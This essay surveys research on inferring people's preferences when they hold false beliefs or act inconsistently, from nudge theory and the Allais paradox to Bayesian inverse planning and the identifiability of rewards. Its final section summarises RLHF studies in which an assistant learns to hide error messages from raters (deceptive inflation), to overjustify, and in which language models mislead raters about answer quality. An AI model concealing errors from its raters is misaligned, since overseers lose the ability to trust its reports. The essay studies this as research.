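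Their main example comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argue for policies that "nudge" people towards better choices. Customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director knows this, and she has to put something there. Sunstein and Thaler say she should arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". But the customers' choices depend on the arrangement, so they don't reveal a stable judgment. Sunstein and Thaler therefore appeal to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

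To test this idea, Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe, who takes whichever is at the front, the cake or the fruit. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, knowledge, reasoning or willpower. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. They ask whether SuperReasoner would make the same choice regardless of which was at the front.

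He might, if his reasoning showed that one of them was better for him overall. But Joe's feelings about health and pleasure may not be definite enough to settle the matter, and greater intelligence wouldn't make them more definite. If so, SuperReasoner has no preference between the two, but he still feels Joe's slight pull towards whatever is at the front, and he can follow it without an error in reasoning. If we insisted that a rational person must have a fixed ranking, he would have to invent one, and we would have no reason to think that Joe had held that ranking all along.

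Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Psychologists have studied the shell in detail, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would arrive at its preferences. They add that the common distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking doesn't help explain this. Slow thinking may have evolved to support fast thinking, and we can't assume that it could produce consistent preferences by itself.

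### Correcting a belief that nobody holds

Purification can look more scientific when it involves an equation. Consider two choices between gambles, from a puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

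Many people take the first option in choice 1 and the second in choice 2. No utility function fits both choices. If we set the utility of winning nothing to 0, the preference in choice 1 implies that 0.11 × U($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × U($2,500,000), and the preference in choice 2 implies the reverse.

One explanation for the pattern is that people give the difference between 99% and 100% more weight than the difference between 10% and 11%. In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed estimating these weights from a person's answers, replacing them with the real probabilities, and using the resulting expected utilities to decide on the person's behalf. A doctor might do this for an unconscious patient who had once filled in a survey about treatments. We did something similar for the man with the petrol.

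But unlike him, the people who answer Allais's questions don't have a false credence. The questions state the probabilities, and someone who has just read that a chance is 1% will say, if asked, that it is 1%. As Infante and colleagues point out, these people choose *as if* they had false beliefs, without actually having them. Leonard Savage, whose axioms the pattern violates, made the usual choices himself when he first saw the puzzle. He then redescribed the gambles as lottery tickets, changed his mind about choice 2, and felt that he had corrected an error. He was entitled to change his mind, but thinking it over differently might have led him to change choice 1 instead.

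Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor can tidy up a patient's answers to use them in a calculation, but they object to the claim that the tidied answers are what the patient really preferred.

### The replies

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions this critique's claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should make choosing easier for people rather than satisfy their purified preferences. In their rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were criticizing.

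Hausman thinks people's choices are only evidence of what would make their lives go well, and that satisfying a preference does not itself do so. Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, lists Hausman's three conditions for relying on this evidence: people have true beliefs about their options, they are good judges of what would benefit them, and they are trying to benefit themselves. This makes purification more modest, since we can discount the evidence from a shopper who is wrong about aspirin without claiming that she has a perfectly rational inner self. Hersch objects that other evidence, such as how satisfied people say they are, may meet similar conditions and support a different policy, and that Hausman gives us no way to choose between them. This is a serious problem for a government that wants to improve welfare, but less serious for us because we are trying to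 identify preferences, and a person can prefer something that doesn't benefit her.

The economist Douglas Bernheim's reply is that his method never needed an inner agent. He and Antonio Rangel proposed to set aside the choices that people make when they misunderstand their options or can't process the relevant information, and to respect whatever preferences stay the same across the remaining choices. Where those choices conflict, the method gives no ranking. (Allcott and Taubinsky describe their experiment in these terms. They set aside the uninformed choices where these differ from the informed ones.)

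In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who could choose between a mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Suppose one student would give both answers, depending on how she was asked. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, she prefers the mug to $2 and prefers $10 to the mug, but the rule doesn't rank the mug against $5. The belief-neutral criterion for the bet about the pillow is cautious in the same way. Infante and colleagues call the basic rule unhelpful because it so often gives no answer. I think that is a point in its favour here, since there may be no answer.

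*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence, based on the difference between procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, and structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If purifying someone's preferences means asking what they would be if they fitted together, we don't have to imagine a hidden reasoner who produces them, which answers the complaint about psychology. However, the student could make her attitudes fit together by valuing the mug at $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between, so we can't tell from consistency alone which of these she really prefers.

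### Is there a fact to correct towards?

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, energy companies sell identical electricity on complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. They want to pay less, and arithmetic can show which tariff costs less. The aspirin study is close to this case. We can identify the shopper's false belief that Bayer will do more for her headache, and that mistake matters because she herself wants to be rid of the headache.

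We can't identify anything that Joe gets wrong. He knows that the cake is cake and that it is at the front. His case would be different if he took the cake because he wrongly assumed that the food at the front was the freshest. The director could then correct him, and what he did next would be good evidence of what he wanted.

Inattention falls somewhere between the two. A shopper may know that bulbs use electricity but not think about it in the store. She believes nothing false, but she wants to save money, and the total cost of each bulb matters to that goal. So there is a standard for correcting her choice, even though the correction is only a reminder. The same would be true of Joe if he had resolved to eat more fruit and the cake had made him forget.

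If the director doesn't know whether Joe has made any such resolution, she might ask him to order in advance, away from the counter. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen similarly asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. They all knew what an apple and a Mars bar were like. Ordering in advance would remove the counter's influence on Joe, but his order might then depend on when he last ate.

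## A walker who heads for a closed restaurant: inferring preferences from mistaken behaviour

Nadia comes out of a station hungry and walks past an open vegetarian café to a noodle shop that is closed. Economists could test what people knew about aspirin or inform them about light bulbs, but suppose we have only a record of Nadia's route. She may prefer noodles and not know the shop is closed, or she may prefer the café and not know it is open. To work out what she wants, we need to know what she believes, and we have to infer both from the same route.

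Suppose the value to her of trying a place is her credence that it is open times the utility of eating there. At least three explanations then fit:

| Explanation | Trying the café | Trying the noodle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers noodles, knows the café is open | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Prefers the café, thinks it is closed | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Likes both equally, unsure about the café | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |

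The noodle shop has the higher expected utility in every row, so all three explanations predict that she will walk there. Given the facts, all three also imply that she objectively prefers the café tonight, because only the café can feed her. But they don't all imply the same preference for tomorrow, when both places will be open and a friend wants to book a table for her.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

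Bayes' rule lets us infer her beliefs and utilities at the same time. We consider every combination she might have and ask how probable each one makes the walk:

P(beliefs, utilities | walk) ∝ P(walk | beliefs, utilities) × P(beliefs, utilities)

Suppose that before the walk we thought the walker was equally likely to prefer noodles or the café, and 80% likely to know the café was open. If she prefers noodles, she walks on in any case. If she prefers the café, she walks on only if she thinks it is closed. Seeing her walk on therefore raises the probability that she prefers noodles to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83. If we had thought she was only 50% likely to know about the café, it would have risen only to 0.67. So our conclusion about her tastes depends on what we assumed about her knowledge.

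Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) argue in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that many of people's mistakes are systematic. Many programs that infer preferences treat mistakes as random instead. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, such a program might infer that she values smoking.

Other researchers had already inferred the preferences of agents with false beliefs. Evans and colleagues added time inconsistency, which means making plans and then abandoning them. Their agents walk around a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. As with the mouse and the cheese, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × EU(action)), where a higher α means more reliable choices. An outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its utility, where k is the strength of the discounting. If k is 1 and a step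 is a day, the agent takes $100 now rather than $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth $55 to it today. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to it today.

This kind of discounting can make someone set out for one restaurant and end up in another. Suppose a doughnut gives Alice 10 units of utility when she arrives and takes away 10 a step later, while a meal at the café gives her 10 units a step after she arrives. She starts three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café. The doughnut is worth 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5 to her and the meal is worth 10/7 ≈ 1.4, so she heads for the café. At the doughnut shop's door, with the café two steps further on, the doughnut is worth 10 − 10/2 = 5 and the meal 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call an agent like Alice naive, because she does not foresee that her preference will change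 on the way. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the change, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

If we see only Beth's detour, and the noodle shop on her way is closed, another possible explanation is that she was heading for the noodles and settled for the café when she found the shop shut. Evans and colleagues' program therefore infers her taste for noodles and her belief about the shop together. If she was confident that the shop was open, a strong liking for noodles makes her detour most probable, but if she thought it was closed, the detour is no evidence of whether she likes them.

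They compared the program's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had seen her choose the café twice before. These participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another, 71 people knew nothing about the walker's beliefs or tastes and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked those explanations higher. Temptation explains these walks only if the utilities lie in a narrow range.

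In the last experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, while a version without time inconsistency favoured doughnuts. Of the people, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. Because the walkers were invented, the experiments could show only that the program's inferences about strangers roughly matched people's, not that either were correct. Evans and colleagues say that further work should prioritise finding a standard other than human judgment.

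### Locked gems and damaged roses

People can also fail to get what they want because they don't think ahead. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models agents that plan only a few steps at a time and sometimes confuse similar goals or make a wrong move. In one maze, an agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent opens the first door without collecting the other keys and gets stuck at the second.

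People who watched this recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although it could no longer reach it. A model that allowed only random slips shifted towards inferring that the agent wanted the yellow gem, because that was the only one still within reach. Alanqary and colleagues' model made the same inference as the people. Across 16 such episodes, its inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgments of 18 people, a higher correlation than the simpler models achieved. It did slightly worse than some of them when the agent had just taken a few false steps. The model assumes that the agent and the observer agree about how the maze works, so it can account for mistakes caused by poor planning but not for those caused by a false belief about which doors are locked.

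In these studies, researchers decided in advance which beliefs and goals the program would consider. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose them instead. The model reads a story, picks the relevant variables, suggests a few values for each and estimates the probabilities for Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another variable or considers an earlier part of the story.

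In one of their stories, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The program must infer whether she believes they are fresh. When it uses only the state of the roses, her observations and her beliefs, it gives a probability of 0.5 that she does. It then adds her goal and her action, which help because someone who wanted a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged.

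On five sets of questions like this, AutoToM answered 81% correctly, while GPT-4o, the language model it used, answered 63% correctly on its own. Newer language models might benefit less from the extra steps. The program stops when its confidence is high enough, whether or not its answer is right, and Zhang and colleagues report that it sometimes leaves out a relevant variable. They could count its mistakes because the stories establish what the characters believe, but we have no known correct answers for Nadia.

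### Planners and rewards

Evans and colleagues could infer preferences from a few short walks because they had assumed a lot about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer without such assumptions. They model a person as a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and false beliefs. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation, and a pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π.

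They assume that the observer already knows her whole policy. Varying the sensor error made the success score more informative about the thermostat, but here there is no more behaviour to observe. Even so, any reward function fits. Whatever R we choose, we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π. For example, all these pairs fit Nadia:

| Planner | Reward | What Nadia is like |
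|---|---|---|
| Looks for the best meal, with a false belief about the noodle shop | High for noodles | Wanted noodles and made a mistake |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Perfectly rational, and wanted to end up at a closed shop |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Perfectly anti-rational, and hated every step |
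| Ignores rewards and does what Nadia does | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Looks for the worst meal, with a false belief about the noodle shop | Low for noodles | Hates noodles and was trying to get them |

These pairs make the same predictions, but correcting her beliefs would have a different effect under each. If she is perfectly rational and wanted to end up at a closed shop, she has no false belief to correct. If she hates noodles and looks for the worst meal, accurate opening hours will help her find another meal she hates.

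A helper that guesses Nadia's preferences wrongly could do her a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the helper does, it will do badly by some reward function, falling short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Since any reward function fits Nadia's behaviour, we cannot rule that one out.

We might expect the strange pairs to be more complicated than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that they are not. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument goes as follows:

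1. If we have any pair that fits Nadia, we can get her policy by running the planner on the reward function. This adds very little to the program, so her policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. If we have her policy, a short program can turn it into the perfectly rational pair, the perfectly anti-rational pair or the pair on which she wants nothing.
3. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits her.
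4. We can also take the sensible pair, reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses them back. This hardly lengthens the program, so a Nadia who hates noodles is about as simple as one who loves them.
5. The sensible pair is probably more complex than the perfectly rational one, because it has to describe all her biases in detail.

The last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with a study in which irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for things, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of human planning would have to include many details like this. The rest of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language. We could invent a language in which a single symbol stood for the sensible pair, but we would first have to know which pair was sensible.

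For the mouse with the defective nose, the same problem with signs produced the tie between wanting cheese and wanting to avoid it. Evans and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only agents with a positive α, which excludes anyone who reliably chooses what she likes least. That assumption is very reasonable for people, but it does not come from observing the walks.

### What else could identify her preferences?

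Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's preferences, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. For Nadia, it might be enough to assume that hungry people usually want food and go where they think they can get it. But assumptions that cover all human behaviour will be harder to find. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments about rationality differ between cultures, and that people's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

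Asking Nadia what she wants still requires assumptions, because her policy includes what she would say. If she hated noodles and always did the opposite of what would serve her, she might tell us she loved them. We have to assume she generally means what she says and knows what she likes. This is safe enough for noodles, but less safe for motives like Fred's. He said he wanted to kill Steve because Steve hurt people, when his real reason was hatred.

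Knowing how Nadia's behaviour comes about might help. A commenter, Veedrac, objected that simplicity might still distinguish a *physical* person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who is so incompetent at pursuing a bad outcome that she achieves a good one. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replies that "Nadia prefers noodles" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world.

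Armstrong compares this "preference stance" with Dennett's intentional stance. We take the intentional stance to predict what someone will do, and the preference stance to find out what she wants so that we can give it to her. An interpretation can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. The five descriptions of Nadia predict her behaviour equally well, but a friend who believed the wrong one might book her a table at a closed restaurant.

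It seems obvious that Nadia wanted a meal, even if preferences are only an interpretation. Armstrong attributes this to our evolved capacity for empathy, which we use to model other people as similar to ourselves. Empathy makes the sensible interpretation easy for us, but an agent without it would find that interpretation complicated. Similarly, "Thor is angry" seems a simple explanation of thunder, although a full account of an angry god would be much more complex than electromagnetism. Armstrong concludes that an AI could predict human behaviour perfectly, decide that people are fully rational, and "not be wrong".

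That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which is about policies and doesn't cover how a person produces her behaviour. Nadia might have something like a mental map with the noodle shop marked as open. Someone else might behave exactly the same way by following an enormous list of instructions. So there could be a fact about which description fits Nadia, even if we couldn't discover it from her behaviour alone.

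### Reading beliefs and values from a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is an attempt to define beliefs and values using this kind of fact. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces it as a goal for an AI, written as a computer program. The program assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. Ku says the only part known to be uncomputable is Kolmogorov complexity, which a finite approximation could replace, but the rest would still take an absurd amount of computation.

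The program first looks for the decision algorithm that a person's brain implements, including its credences and preferences. The algorithm must have the same causal structure as the brain's processes and give a compact account of the brain's behaviour. It must also be charitable, making the person as coherent and as rational in choosing means to her ends as possible. The program then works out what her mental states are about. The simplest refer only to her own sensations. More complex ones, such as "the cause of this sensation", are built from these using logic and causation, so they can refer to things outside her.

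For Nadia, the program might find one state that works like a high credence that the noodle shop is open, and another that works like a desire for noodles. It would probably reject the description in which she wants each step for its own sake, because probably nothing in her brain corresponds to a separate reward for each step. But a description with all the signs reversed could have the same causal structure as the sensible one. We would need charity to exclude it, so MetaEthical.AI still seems to rely on a normative assumption, though one that most people would accept.

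Ku also wants to correct people's values. A person has higher-order standards for deciding what to value and how to make decisions. The program considers many ways her brain could develop, gives more weight to those that better satisfy her standards without changing her values for unrelated reasons, and combines the resulting values. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku says that conscious desires do not matter much unless these standards endorse them. If Nadia's standards favoured healthier food, the program might infer that she valued the café more, even if she craved noodles and knew exactly what was in them. This is closer to Railton's fully informed adviser than to keeping her utilities and correcting her credences.

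One commenter asked what would happen if people's social surroundings led them to want to protect their moral views from further reflection. Ku answered that the theory would use only correct reasoning from people's fundamental standards and would leave out biases like this. A simulation of a whole person would include them. But to apply Ku's theory, we would need to know which changes count as correct reasoning, and Carlsmith's example of the novel that makes altruists selfish shows how hard that can be to settle.

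Another commenter argued that we can't read a person's desires from her brain alone. A thermostat's metal strip opens and closes a switch, but we can't tell what the thermostat's goal is unless we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. On this view, a simple thermostat would have a goal about its temperature reading, while Nadia can want real noodles because she can reason about what causes her sensations.

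The commenter then asked *for whom* "Nadia wants noodles" is a better explanation. Someone who could predict every particle in her brain would not need to mention her desires. The commenter would want to tell such a being to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality". This is close to Armstrong's view, except that the person being interpreted chooses the interpretation.

### Ratings from people with false beliefs

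Companies already train AI systems using inferences about what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and a program learns a reward function that predicts their choices. Developers then train the system to get a high reward. If the people are wrong about what the system did, the system may learn to do something they don't want.

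Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early example in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 study in which language models misled people who had limited time or expertise into thinking the models' answers and programs were better than they were.

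Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of how this happens. A rater sees a record o of what a system did and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each sequence of events s that might have produced it. If G(s) is how good that sequence would be, she values the record at

V(o) = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s)

The larger the difference in V between two records, the more likely she is to choose the one with the higher V. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it treats V(o) as the value of what really happened.

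In one of their examples, an assistant installs a driver, which is worth 1, and may then try to install a second program, which is worth another 10. A failed attempt costs 5, and hiding the error message costs a further 1. Suppose the attempt has a 0.5 chance of working. If it fails and the assistant hides the error, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the driver. The rater thinks these two explanations are equally likely, so she values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. If she sees the error, she values the log at 1 − 5 = −4. On average, the assistant's options are worth:

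| What the assistant does | Real value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the second program and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second program and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |

Showing errors is actually better, but the assistant will learn to hide them, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. In this example, the assistant would not learn to hide errors if the rater believed the probability of a hidden error was above 5/6 whenever she saw the ambiguous log.

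But a suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose the second program has only a 0.1 chance of working, so the assistant should stop after the driver. If the rater is 90% confident that the log from stopping there conceals an error, she values it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. She values trying the second program and showing any errors at −2.5 on average, so the assistant learns to try it even though it will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the assistant does something worse to avoid giving a bad impression. They prove that if the record depends only on what happened, and RLHF picks a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

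Their remedy is to look for a reward function that would explain the ratings, given what the rater *believed* had happened. In four simulated cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong action, this led to the right action in three, though Lang and colleagues consider one of those successes lucky. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors because the ratings did not contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the rater thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, we could add 100 to the value of one and subtract 100 from the other without changing any of her ratings, so we may not be able to tell what she wants even if we know exactly what she believes.

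Lang and Forré think it is unrealistic for raters to have probabilities for whole sequences of events. In their version, a rater thinks about features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The value of what happened is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much she likes it. Her rating uses the features she believes are present instead:

Real value = sum over features of (actual strength × how much she likes it)

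Rating = sum over features of (believed strength × how much she likes it)

Suppose she gives one video a 10 because she believes the hand grasped the ball, and another a 6 because she believes it grasped the ball but broke a cup. If these are the only features she cares about, grasping the ball is worth 10 to her and breaking a cup is worth −4. We can conclude this even if both beliefs are false. If the hand really broke a cup without grasping the ball, the real value was −4, although no video looked like that to her. But if she had never believed that a cup was broken, her ratings could not have shown how much she minds that. In general, her ratings determine the real values if we can write every actual combination of features as a weighted sum of combinations she believed she saw.

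This requires us to know what she believed. Lang and Forré point out that we can always fit her ratings with a model that has a single feature, "goodness", and assigns each event the amount it has and the amount she thinks it has. But we would already need to know her values to write that model down. To get a useful model, they suggest adapting a large AI model whose internal features could be translated into the features people think about. It would need to be able to represent any values and ratings that her actual beliefs allow, but it would not have to match those beliefs exactly. This is a preliminary proposal for future experiments.

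Raters can also be wrong about what a system is able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers someone who prefers one path for an agent because she wrongly believes that the agent will act optimally after training. A short cut along a cliff may be the best route for a robot that never slips, but a clumsier robot trained on her ratings might fall off. In a human study, the researchers changed people's beliefs about an agent's abilities and found that their stated preferences changed too. They suggest that such interventions could help bring raters' beliefs closer to what the agent can really do. If we can tell the rater how often the robot slips before she chooses a path, we won't have to work out afterwards how much of her choice was due to a mistake.
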